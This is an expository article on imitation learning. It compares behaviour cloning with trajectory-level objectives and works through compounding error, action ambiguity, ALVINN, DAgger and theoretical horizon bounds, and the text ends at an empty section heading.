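# Learning from demonstrated actions or from whole trajectories: compounding errors and ambiguous actions in imitation learning

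## Imitating actions and imitating trajectories

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone or something doing it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that people can often demonstrate a behaviour that they could not program. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, works by trial and error from a numerical reward, which can be hard to specify well. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example of a task that is easier to demonstrate than to write a reward for. Researchers have used imitation to drive cars and to fly model helicopters. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to imitate expert play from 30 million recorded positions, then improved by playing against itself. A language model that learns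 to predict the next word of human text is also doing imitation learning, as Foster and colleagues show in detail.

The simplest method splits the recordings into separate situations and trains the learner to predict what the expert did in each one. Researchers have argued since the late 1980s about whether predicting individual actions well is enough, and many have proposed that the learner imitate whole sequences of behaviour instead.

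### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle in the middle of a road. A human driver has done it many times, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses the same example with a racing driver. We can divide the drive into short steps, say ten a second. At each step the car is in a *state*, which consists of its position, heading and speed, and the obstacle's location. The driver chooses an *action*, here a steering angle. The next state depends on the current state and the action, with some randomness from gusts or a wet surface. The *transition probability* describes that randomness.

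An *episode* is one complete pass, and its *horizon*, written H, is the number of steps in it. A ten-second pass at ten steps per second has H = 100. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. A *rollout* is the trajectory that results when a policy controls the car.

The *expert* is the person or program whose recorded behaviour the learner imitates. Foster and colleagues stress that the expert can be any policy, not necessarily an optimal one, so a driver who always brakes late can still be the expert. They measure the learner by its shortfall, which is the expert's average total reward minus the learner's, on a reward that the learner never observes.

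### Behaviour cloning and its three losses

*Behaviour cloning* fits a policy to all the recorded state-action pairs by ordinary supervised learning, as one would fit a classifier to labelled photographs. The designer must still choose a loss, the number that measures how badly the policy's action misses the recorded one, and three losses are common.

The *zero-one loss* is 1 if the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 if it matches. It works when there are only a few distinct actions, such as left, right and brake. It is nearly useless for a steering angle, because an output of 9.9 degrees gets a loss of 1 if the expert steered 10.

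The *squared loss* is the square of the difference between the predicted and recorded values, so a prediction of 7 degrees against a recorded 10 gives a loss of 9. Osa and colleagues describe it as the most common choice.

The *log loss*, which applies to policies that give probabilities, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action. The loss is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, about 4.6 for 0.01, and infinite for zero. Language models train on this loss.

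Cloning with squared loss is equivalent to cloning with log loss when the policy can only express a single bell curve of fixed width, centred on the predicted angle. The log loss is then the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles, times a constant, plus another constant. Osa and colleagues go through the algebra.

### Two ways it can go wrong

All three losses measure *training error*, the learner's error in states that the expert visited. The error that matters in practice is *execution error*, which is how much worse than the expert the learner does when it drives. The two can differ because a driver's actions affect which states come next. If the cloned policy steers slightly wide, the car reaches a state that is less well covered by the demonstrations, where the policy may steer worse and take the car even further from what the expert did. This is *compounding error*,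 and in the worst cases it grows much faster than the horizon does.

The other problem, *action ambiguity*, can arise without drift. The recordings contain different actions for situations that the policy cannot distinguish. For example, the driver steered left around an obstacle on Monday and right around it on Tuesday. A policy that must output a single steering angle may average the two and steer into the obstacle.

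Both problems appear in one of the earliest systems, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevrolet van along roads. *ALVINN* describes the 1988 version, which learned from 1,200 computer-generated road pictures rather than from a human driver. The pictures placed the vehicle at many positions and angles on the road, and each was paired with the curve that would bring the van back to the road's centre seven metres ahead. After training, the system drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

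Pomerleau already wanted to train on real images from a human driver, but he noted in the same paper that training must include examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as accurate driving. A careful driver makes few mistakes, and so supplies almost no examples of recovery.

Pomerleau switched to training on human driving anyway, because the synthetic images took about six hours to compute and busier roads would have needed a far more elaborate generator. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he describes simulating driving mistakes with software that shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 metres. The software moved nearby pixels more than distant ones to keep the perspective right. Each frame thus gave fourteen extra images, as if the van had strayed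 up to 1.75 metres from its real position.

The driver's steering angle would be wrong for a van in those positions, so every shifted picture needed a new label. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau used the angle that would bring the displaced van to the point the person was steering towards, a fixed distance ahead. That version also rotated the images by up to six degrees. After about five minutes of watching a person drive at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20, the van's top speed. A later chapter, Pomerleau (1993), *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving*, reports speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

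Neither of the papers on shifted images reports a controlled run without them, so ALVINN is good evidence of what an engineer expected to go wrong but doesn't show how badly it would have gone. The fix also relied on two things available in road following, the camera's geometry and a simple formula for the right correction, and nobody has such a formula for a task like tying a knot.

Action ambiguity appeared at forks in the road. The 1988 network had a row of output units for different curves, and at a fork two widely separated units could be highly active at once, one for each branch. The van followed whichever unit was most active at that moment, so ALVINN did not average the two branches. Pomerleau reports that the commanded direction often oscillated between them instead.

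### The likelihood of a whole trajectory

If cloning fails because it treats a drive as a set of separate moments, the obvious remedy is to imitate the whole drive. Ke and colleagues argue that people really want the learner's distribution of trajectories to match the expert's. The most natural way to pursue this is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the available policy that makes the whole demonstrated trajectories most probable.

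This turns out to be behaviour cloning again. To see why, write τ for a trajectory, π for the policy, P₀ for the probability of the starting state and P for the transition probability. The probability that π produces τ is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = P_0(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\, P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h, a_h).$$

That is, the car starts somewhere; then at each step the policy picks an action and the world picks the next state. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the terms sort themselves into two groups:

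$$\log p_\pi(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi(a_h\mid s_h) \;+\; \Big[\log P_0(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\log P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The square bracket depends on the road, the tyres and the weather, but not on the policy. Choosing π to maximise the left-hand side is therefore the same as choosing π to maximise the first sum, which is minus the total log loss over the recorded steps. The same holds when we sum over all the demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove the equivalence in this form.

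Suppose a demonstration has two steps, and the start and the two transitions have probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.056. Policy A gives the recorded actions probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, and policy B gives them 0.6 and 0.6. The whole trajectory has probability 0.45 × 0.056 = 0.0252 under A and 0.36 × 0.056 = 0.0202 under B, so it is 1.25 times as likely under A. The summed log losses are 0.80 for A and 1.02 for B, so A is also better by this measure, and the gap of 0.22 is the logarithm of 1.25. The factor of 0.056 cancels out of the comparison, so the result would be the same for any other positive value, even an unknown one.

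The argument asks for very little. The expert need not be good, the horizon need not be short, and the learner's designers need not know how the car responds to the wheel. The policy class need not even contain the expert's policy, and this is where squared loss comes back in. Since squared-loss cloning is log-loss cloning with one fixed bell curve, it too maximises the likelihood of whole trajectories, within that cramped set of policies. The car that Ke and colleagues describe, which averages left and right and hits the obstacle, uses exactly such a policy. Maximising trajectory likelihood would not have saved it, because cloning had already done so. (Zero-one loss falls outside the equivalence, a difference that matters in the proofs about horizon.)

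So "imitate the trajectory, not the action" is not yet a proposal. A trajectory-level objective has to contain something that this calculation leaves out.

### What a trajectory-level objective has to add

One candidate is the learner's own driving. The likelihood above evaluates the policy's probabilities only at states from the expert's recordings, so it includes no rollouts of the learner.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, makes the gap easy to see, because it is not symmetric. Write π_E for the expert's policy. Measured from the expert's trajectories to the learner's, the divergence is

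$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\pi_E}\,\|\,p_\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert's rollouts}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_E(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}\right],$$

an identity that *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses in its proofs about cloning. Minimising it is log-loss cloning once more, in the limit of unlimited data. Measured in the other direction it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_{\pi_E})=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner's rollouts}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_E(a_h\mid s_h)}\right].$$

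Both divergences compare whole trajectories, but each can be written as a sum over single steps because the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio. Whether an objective is defined over steps or trajectories is therefore a poor predictor of its effect. The reverse version averages over the states that the learner reaches, so a policy that drifts towards the ditch is penalised for its actions beside the ditch.

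The drawback is that the reverse version requires the expert's action probabilities in states the expert may never have visited, which recordings alone cannot provide. Someone has to run the learner, then either ask the expert what to do in the states it reached or estimate the mismatch another way. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents three methods as foundational, and two of them, DAgger and GAIL, differ from cloning by running the learner during training. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) lets the learner act, collects the expert's answers for the states it reached, and trains on the enlarged dataset. GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning) needs no further answers from the expert. It trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and adjusts the policy until the classifier can no longer do so.

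ALVINN's shifted images are a crude relative of DAgger. They simulated what the van would see in states the learner was likely to reach, and a formula supplied the action labels in place of the expert. Pomerleau addressed compounding error by changing which states the network trained on. The images were still single snapshots, not sequences, and the loss remained per-step.

Apprenticeship learning also adds a reward. As *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) describes it, the learner infers a reward function that rates the expert's policy above others, then looks for a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) models the probability of an expert trajectory as growing exponentially with its total reward.

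The remaining addition is to have the policy predict several actions together. Unlike the other additions, it changes the policy rather than the score, and it needs no rollouts. A cloned policy usually chooses one action at a time from the current observation. Suppose the driver picks a side while the obstacle is still far off, and the camera image barely changes for two steps. The recordings then contain left-left and right-right in equal numbers. A policy that gives each side probability one half at each step will produce left-right or right-left half of the time, which no driver ever did. This is a small version of ALVINN's oscillation at the fork. A policy that predicts both actions together can give left-left and right-right probability one half each, making each demonstration twice as probable as under the step-by-step policy (1/2 against 1/4).

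This is consistent with the equivalence, which compares objectives for a fixed set of policies, because predicting actions jointly enlarges that set. How much this helps depends on what the policy can already observe. In a language model, the state at each step is the prompt plus every word so far, so it includes the model's earlier choices. Foster and colleagues note that step-by-step prediction can then represent any distribution over sequences. A driving policy that works from one camera frame has no record of the side it chose a moment ago.

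## Proofs for discrete actions: when error grows with the square of the horizon

Pomerleau expected a cloned driver to drift, and in 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved how large the resulting loss of reward can be. They considered discrete actions, where the learner either matches the expert or doesn't, and a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. If a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, its total reward over an episode of H steps falls short of the expert's by at most the order of min(H, εH²). Doubling the length of a drive can therefore quadruple the loss, even if the training error stays the same. Much of the later theory is about whether this quadratic growth is inherent in imitation or results only from one way of learning and analysing it.

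### One mistake and no way back

Put the expert and the learner in two identical cars on identical roads, with the same gusts at the same moments. While they choose the same actions, the cars stay in the same states and earn the same rewards. At step t the learner can be behind only if it has already chosen a wrong action, at that step or earlier. Until its first wrong action it sees exactly the states that the expert sees, where its chance of error is ε per step, so the chance that the cars have parted by step t is at most tε. A step after the parting costs at most 1. Adding up the steps gives

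$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H} t\,\varepsilon\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}\;\le\;\varepsilon H^2 .$$

The shortfall can't exceed H either, since H is all the reward there is. (If ε is only an average over the steps, the errors may all fall at the start of the drive. The factor of one half then disappears, but εH² still holds.)

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, sketch the worst case, a learner that is lost for good after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and it costs all the H − t + 1 steps that remain. The expected loss is therefore

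$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;=\;H-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\right)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A policy with ε = 0.001 gets 999 steps in 1,000 right. On a ten-second pass of 100 steps, its expected loss is about 4.9 steps. On a 100-second drive of 1,000 steps, its expected loss is about 368 steps, which is about 75 times as large for a drive ten times as long. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 1.

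Ross and Bagnell also gave a small example in which a policy with error rate ε loses about εH². Rajaraman and colleagues point out that ordinary cloning solves this example perfectly after a single demonstration. So a policy with low training error can perform badly, but the example gives no reason to think that a sensible learner would end up with such a policy.

### Labels for the states the learner reaches

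Cloning does not control how the policy behaves once its car has diverged from the expert's. DAgger, which Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, addresses this over repeated rounds. In each round, the learner drives, the expert labels the states it reaches, and the policy is retrained with those labels. In the version that Foster and colleagues analyse, the final policy is a mixture that picks one of the rounds' policies at random for each episode.

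How much this helps depends on how forgiving the road is. Write Q_h(s, a) for the average reward still to come when the car is in state s at step h, takes action a, and has the expert at the wheel from then on. The *recoverability parameter* is

$$\mu=\max_{s,a,h}\Big[\,Q_h\big(s,\pi_E(s)\big)-Q_h(s,a)\Big]_+ ,$$

where the plus sign turns negative differences into zero. In words, μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road it might be about one step's reward. On a cliff road it can be as large as H.

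The bound is proved by replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Suppose the learner drives the first k steps and the expert drives the rest, so that k = 0 is the expert's drive and k = H is the learner's. Raising k by one changes a single action, in a state that the learner's own driving has led to, and the expert drives afterwards. That change adds at most μ to the shortfall if the learner's action is wrong and nothing if it is right. The total shortfall after H changes is therefore at most μHε′, where ε′ is the learner's error rate on its own states. With ε′ = 0.001 and μ = 1, the bound is 0.1 for 100 steps and 1 for 1,000, the same figures as for harmless mistakes. With μ = H, it is H²ε′, which again grows with the square of the horizon.

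Cloning keeps ε, the error on the expert's states, small. A policy with a tiny ε can still have a very large ε′, the error on the states the learner itself visits. DAgger trains on those states, so its training reduces ε′.

To compare methods fairly, we need to express the error in terms of the amount of data. Let Π be the set of policies the learner can choose from, |Π| the number of policies in it, and n the number of episodes. The logarithm of |Π| is a standard measure of how much there is to learn, and is about 13.8 for a million policies. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, Foster and colleagues give DAgger's shortfall as on the order of μH log|Π|/n.

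### A barrier for lookup tables

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could keep error from growing with the square of the horizon without relying on a small μ. They studied the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate lookup table for each step of the episode, listing an action for each of |S| states.

Suppose the learner copies the expert in any state that the N demonstrations reached at the same step, and guesses elsewhere. If a state comes up at some step with probability p, the chance that all N demonstrations miss it and the next drive hits it is p(1−p)^N, which is below 1/N for every p. The chance is small even for common states, since the demonstrations have probably covered them. Summing over the |S| states gives an error rate of at most |S|/N. Substituting this for ε in Ross and Bagnell's bound gives a shortfall of order |S|H²/N.

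A matching lower bound shows that for every learner there is a task on which it loses at least |S|H²/N, up to a constant. This holds even if the expert is deterministic, and even if the learner can choose the actions itself for N episodes and query the expert along the way. In a state it has never seen, the learner knows neither the expert's action nor where its own actions would lead, and a task can be designed so that it then loses the reward for the rest of the episode. DAgger therefore can't improve on cloning in the worst case. This is consistent with DAgger's own bound, because the hard tasks must be ones where a single mistake can lose much of the episode's reward, and μ is then close to H.

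A simulator can reduce the shortfall, although querying the expert does not. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, Rajaraman and colleagues' MIMIC-MD algorithm brings the shortfall for a deterministic expert down to order |S|H^(3/2)/N. It copies the expert exactly in the states that the demonstrations cover. In the other states, it chooses actions that bring the learner's distribution of states close to the expert's. With 50 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, and leaving constants out, the shortfall is 50 steps for cloning and 5 for MIMIC-MD. The best lower bound they could prove for this setting is |S|H/N, or half a step in this example, so a better algorithm may exist.

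MIMIC-MD is early evidence that matching more than actions helps. But the gain comes from knowing how the environment responds to actions, and the algorithm still imitates action by action wherever it has the data.

### Counting the episodes that contain a mistake

In 2024 Foster and colleagues reopened the question for general policy classes, including neural networks. Their main theorem concerns plain cloning with log loss. If the expert is deterministic and the policy class contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ

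$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where R is the range of the total reward over an episode. H appears nowhere on its own. When the reward is a single point for arriving safely, R is 1, and the length of the trip doesn't enter the formula at all. When every step can earn a point, R equals H and the shortfall grows in proportion to H, as DAgger's does when μ is about 1. The learner gets this without asking the expert a single question.

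The proof replaces the error per step by the chance that two policies disagree *anywhere* in an episode. Run policy π, and at every state it visits ask what π′ would do there. Call d(π, π′) the probability that at least one answer differs from what π did. The probability of agreement all the way through is

$$1-d(\pi,\pi')=\sum_{\text{trajectories}}P_0(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\,\pi'(a_h\mid s_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h).$$

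This formula is symmetric in the two policies, so d(π, π′) = d(π′, π), and the test gives the same result on the expert's states as on the learner's. The error per step is not symmetric, which is why ε and ε′ could differ. The two cars from earlier travel together until the first disagreement, so a passenger in either car sees it happen at the same place.

The shortfall is at most R times d, because episodes without a disagreement earn the same reward and the others lose at most R. The data bound d, and the argument is shortest when all the policies in the class are deterministic. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction d of episodes matches all n demonstrations with probability (1−d)^n, which is at most e^(−dn). The chance that at least one of the |Π| policies disagrees this often or more and still matches every demonstration is at most |Π|e^(−dn), which equals δ when d = log(|Π|/δ)/n.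 So, with probability at least 1−δ, every policy that reproduces all the demonstrations has a shortfall of at most R log(|Π|/δ)/n. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, at most 1.8 per cent of episodes contain a disagreement, so the shortfall is at most 1.8 steps' worth of reward in a 100-step episode, or 18 in a 1,000-step episode.

Log loss extends this to policies that give probabilities. Log-loss cloning is maximum likelihood over whole trajectories, and classical results on maximum likelihood bound the distance between the learned and the true distribution. The distance here is the squared Hellinger distance,

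$$D^2(p,q)=\sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{p(\tau)}-\sqrt{q(\tau)}\Big)^2,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no trajectory in common. Cloning brings it down to 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, and for a deterministic expert d is at most four times the distance.

Zero-one loss does equally well in the short proof above, but only because the fit is perfect. If training stops with an average error of ε per step, the shortfall can again be as large as RHε. Foster and colleagues show that with log loss, an imperfect fit adds only R times the excess loss to the shortfall. This comparison slightly favors log loss because they measure its excess per episode and the zero-one error per step. An excess log loss of ε at each step would total Hε over the episode, making the added term RHε.

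### How both results can be true

Ross and Bagnell's bound and the new one are both correct. The usual derivation of the quadratic bound first uses a standard argument to put the error per step at about log|Π|/n, then multiplies it by H² to account for compounding. Each stage is exact in some examples, but not in the same ones.

Consider two policies with ε = 0.001. The first makes mistakes at random moments and never recovers from them. On a 100-step drive it loses the 4.9 steps calculated above. But 9.5 per cent of demonstrations contain a state where it would go wrong, so the chance that it agrees with 50 demonstrations in a row is under 1 per cent. On 1,000-step drives, 63 per cent of demonstrations contain such a state, and at least one of 50 is practically certain to. The second policy is perfect except on snow, where it is wrong at every step, and one drive in 1,000 takes place on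 snow. It can easily agree with 50 demonstrations, or even 500. But it loses only 0.1 steps per 100-step drive on average, because its mistakes all fall in the same few drives. For error to grow with the square of the horizon, mistakes must be spread widely enough to ruin most long drives, yet be absent from the demonstrations. This can't happen if one policy serves all the steps and fits the data perfectly.

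This argument does not apply to the lookup tables of Rajaraman and colleagues, because every step has its own table. A demonstration of 100 steps tests each of 100 tables only once, and each table can still contain its own rare error. In the formula, log|Π| becomes a sum of H terms, one per step, which restores the missing factor of H. The table below gives the orders of growth for a deterministic expert and a reward of up to 1 per step. L is the logarithm of the number of policies available at one step.

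| | Cloning with log loss | DAgger with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One policy shared by all steps | HL/n | μHL/n |
| A separate policy for each step | H²L/n | μHL/n |

DAgger's advantage is in the bottom row, but Foster and colleagues note that virtually all empirical work on imitation shares parameters across steps, which puts it in the top row. For example, the same neural network drives the car at step 1 and at step 90.

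They also prove that no algorithm, interactive or not, can do better than order H/n for every shared class, even with only two candidate policies and μ = 1. In the snow example, suppose one drive in 100 is on snow from start to finish, and two candidate experts differ only on those drives. After 100 episodes, there is a 37 per cent chance that none was on snow, whether the expert drove or only answered questions. The learner must then guess how the expert drives on snow, and a wrong guess loses a point at every step of every snowy drive.

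The theorem has limits that matter for robots. Sharing parameters keeps log|Π| fixed only if longer tasks don't require a richer policy. Networks have infinitely many possible parameter settings, so |Π| must be replaced by a count of the settings that differ noticeably. For a softmax policy with d adjustable weights on fixed features, this makes the distance roughly d/n, with a logarithmic dependence on H. The disagreement argument also requires actions that can match exactly. Two steering policies that always differ by a tenth of a degree disagree in every episode, so their probability of disagreement is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

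### Experts who vary their actions

A driver who tosses a coin at the obstacle disagrees with himself on half of his drives. For such an expert d is useless even when the learner is perfect, and Foster and colleagues work with the Hellinger distance directly. The price is a slower rate. Up to constants and a logarithm, the shortfall becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}}+\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

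where σ² adds up, over the steps, the variance in future reward that comes from the expert's own choice of action. It is never more than R².

In the worst case, with a point available at every step, σ is about H, and the shortfall is of order H√(log|Π|/n). Getting within one point of the expert on a 100-step drive then takes about 10,000 × log|Π| demonstrations, compared with about 100 × log|Π| when the expert is deterministic. The number of demonstrations now grows with the square of the horizon, but drifting off the road is not the cause. A matching lower bound holds for interactive learners too.

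The worst case requires an expert whose random choices affect future reward. If passing on the left and passing on the right earn the same reward from then on, choosing between them at random adds nothing to σ². An expert who sometimes brakes late and loses reward as a result does add to σ². If no single action raises or lowers the future reward by more than a constant, σ² grows only in proportion to H, and so does the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy.

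Rajaraman and colleagues show that cloning keeps the faster 1/N rate on lookup tables with a randomising expert, apart from a factor of log N. This is compatible with the result above because it concerns the *expected* shortfall. With small tables, the learner can play each action as often as the expert did, and it does better than the expert about as often as it does worse, so the errors largely cancel on average. Foster and colleagues' result is more useful to someone who trains one robot. They prove that on any one occasion the shortfall can still be of the larger size, with a probability that doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

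### When no available policy matches the expert

Realizability, the assumption that the policy class contains the expert's policy, is the assumption most likely to fail. A small language model can't reproduce a large one exactly, and a policy that sees one camera frame can't reproduce a driver who remembers the last ten. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare cloning with the best policy in the class when none is perfect. They define a factor C such that, with unlimited data, the learned policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is at most C times that of the best policy. They prove that for log loss, C can grow in proportion to the horizon H.

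In an invented example, each drive has 1,000 steps and the class contains two policies. Policy A is perfect by day, but on the one drive in 1,000 that happens at night, it gives the expert's action a probability of only 0.01 at each step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.996 at every step, day and night. The average log loss per drive is 0.001 × 1,000 × 4.6 = 4.6 for A and 1,000 × 0.004 = 4.0 for B. Cloning therefore tends to pick B, and more data make that choice more likely. Yet A completes 99.9 per cent of drives without a mistake, and B under 2 per cent. A loses because its log loss on the rare night drives, summed over 1,000 steps, outweighs its perfect record by day. If A had given the expert's night-time actions a probability of zero, its log loss would have been infinite, and *any* policy that never gave the expert's action zero probability would have beaten it.

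In theory, a trajectory-level objective solves the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a method from statistics called the ρ-estimator, which compares policies in pairs. For each demonstration, it takes the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to the whole sequence of actions and maps that ratio to a score between −1 and 1. It then chooses the policy that does best in its least favourable comparison. In the example, only one drive in 1,000 is a night drive, and it can take at most 1 from A's total. Each ordinary drive adds 0.76, because A makes the demonstration 55 times as likely as B does, so the ρ-estimator picks A. In general, its C is a constant that does not depend on the length of the episode.

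Trajectory likelihood splits into separate steps because the logarithm turns a product into a sum. A bounded function of the product doesn't split this way, so the objective scores the whole episode, and it needs neither rollouts nor further answers from the expert. The difference between per-step and whole-trajectory losses also matters when the learner has access to the expert's probabilities, as when a small model learns from a large one. Mixing those probabilities into the loss one step at a time leaves C at roughly H, while mixing them in once per trajectory makes C a constant.

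The ρ-estimator is hard to compute because it has to search for a best policy against a worst-case rival, through a product of H ratios. Rohatgi and colleagues call it impractical. They also show that, for a simple family of sequence models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can make C grow more slowly than every fixed power of H. No one has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm with a factor of √H. When there are only two actions, learning the sequence in blocks of K steps reduces the factor to about H/K, but the running time rises steeply with K.

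Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that when each step has its own parameters, C must grow in proportion to H for every method that minimises a sum of losses over separate steps, including some interactive algorithms. This theorem deserves less weight than it first seems to, because in the tasks used to prove it, the best policy's distance from the expert is 2^(−H). For 100 steps that is below 10^(−30), and a hundred times as much is still negligible, a weakness they point out themselves. The result for log loss doesn't depend on such tiny numbers.

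How bad misspecification looks also depends on how error is measured. The Hellinger distance treats a trajectory with one slip as a different trajectory, and so as a possible total loss. If each slip in the example loses only one step, B loses about 4 steps per drive and A about 1 on average, so cloning's choice of B is worse by a factor of four rather than a thousand. Foster and colleagues had already shown that log loss avoids the factor of H when some policy in the class is close to the expert in χ²-divergence, which averages the ratio of the expert's probability to the policy's. This condition is much stricter, and policy A fails it with a divergence of about 10^1997.

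### Where interactive labels still win

DAgger can still help, and Foster and colleagues construct cases in which interaction has benefits unrelated to the horizon. In one two-step case, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, and the second action is easy to get right wherever the first one led. A learner with only recordings has to learn this rule, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the rule's complexity. DAgger can get the first action wrong, query the expert for the second, and match the expert's reward after a few episodes.

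Another of their cases contains a state that the expert never enters, where the expert's answer would reveal which of two policies the expert follows. A learner that deliberately goes there and asks can identify the policy almost immediately. DAgger gains nothing because it only asks about states it reaches by imitating the expert. They describe these constructions as somewhat contrived, which is fair. They also note that the early DAgger experiments used hinge or squared losses, so some of the reported advantage over cloning may come from the loss or from other factors.

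A less contrived argument for interactive methods depends on how we measure the expert's work. The comparisons so far count episodes, so labelling a whole drive counts as one unit of work. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count labelled states instead, and prove that interactive methods can then beat cloning.

A rough calculation from the bounds above shows how the learner could need fewer labels. Suppose the expert supplies m labels in total. If these come as full demonstrations, they cover m/H drives, and cloning's shortfall is of order H² log|Π|/m. If the learner instead drives m times and asks the expert about one randomly chosen step per drive, the error on the learner's own states is of order log|Π|/m, and the shortfall is of order μH log|Π|/m. When μ is about 1, this is smaller by a factor of H. States within one drive tend to be similar, so one label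 from a snowy drive can be as informative as a hundred from the same drive.

The calculation doesn't count the effort of letting the learner drive, and assumes that a person can name the right action for an isolated state as easily as they can perform it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a simulated car with a program as the expert, but doubtful for a real car, since someone has to sit in it while it makes mistakes. Li and Zhang allow recorded and interactive labels to take different amounts of effort, and propose an algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, that combines recorded demonstrations with interactive labels, which the expert gives for single states on request. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source alone, and they give a task on which the combination takes much less effort. In their experiments on simulated walking and similar control tasks, the interactive and combined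 methods consistently beat cloning as long as an interactive label counted as only modestly more effort than a recorded one.

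## Proofs for continuous actions: when error grows exponentially

The proofs for discrete actions rely on the learner's actions exactly matching the expert's, but continuous actions such as steering angles almost never match exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows this with a small learning problem. The expert's action depends on a single number between 0 and 1, through an unknown function whose slope is at most 1. The learner gets the exact action at n random points. It can then predict the action elsewhere with an error of about 1/n, since there is usually a recorded point nearby. But a new point has zero probability of coinciding with a recorded one, and for the hardest functions of this kind the zero-one loss stays at 1 for every n.

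A theory for continuous actions therefore has to measure how far each action is from the expert's and determine how that difference affects later states.

### A small error on a forgiving road

Suppose a road is slightly trough-shaped, so that a car that is off centre rolls back by itself. Write x for the car's distance from the centre and u for the steering correction, and let the next position be

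$$x' = 0.9x + u .$$

The expert drives exactly along the centre, so every recorded state is x = 0 and every recorded action is u = 0. Suppose cloning produces the policy u = 0.2x + 0.01. Its training error is only 0.01 at every step. When this policy steers the car, the next position is x' = 1.1x + 0.01. A car that starts in the centre would stay there without steering, but under this policy it is 11.6 units from the centre after 50 steps and about 1,378 units after 100.

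The error grows because of the policy's coefficient of 0.2, not because of the road. The coefficient makes the policy steer further out the further the car is from the centre. A policy with u = −0.2x + 0.01 has the same training error, but its car never gets further than 0.034 from the centre. The recordings contain only the state x = 0, so they can't be used to tell the two policies apart.

Control theory has a name for each half of this story. A system is *open-loop stable* if it forgets disturbances when the actions are fixed in advance. It is *closed-loop stable* under a policy if it forgets disturbances while that policy reacts to the state. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of both. Take two runs of the same system, one with states x and actions u, the other with states x′ and actions u′. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

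$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\| .$$

On the trough-shaped road, C is 1 and ρ is 0.9. The effect of one wrong push of size 1 fades to 0.35 after ten more steps. If actions fixed in advance are each off by 0.01, their combined effect never exceeds 0.1. Closed-loop stability requires the same inequality to hold when u is a push added to the policy's own action.

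If the *learner's* policy makes the system closed-loop stable, compounding is harmless. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the shortfall is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total training error, where L is the steepest slope of the policy, assuming that the reward, too, changes gradually with the state and the action. For u = −0.2x + 0.01, the factor is about 7.3, however long the drive. A designer who knew how the road responds could consider only policies that meet this stability condition, but recordings alone don't provide that knowledge.

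### Two cars with identical recordings

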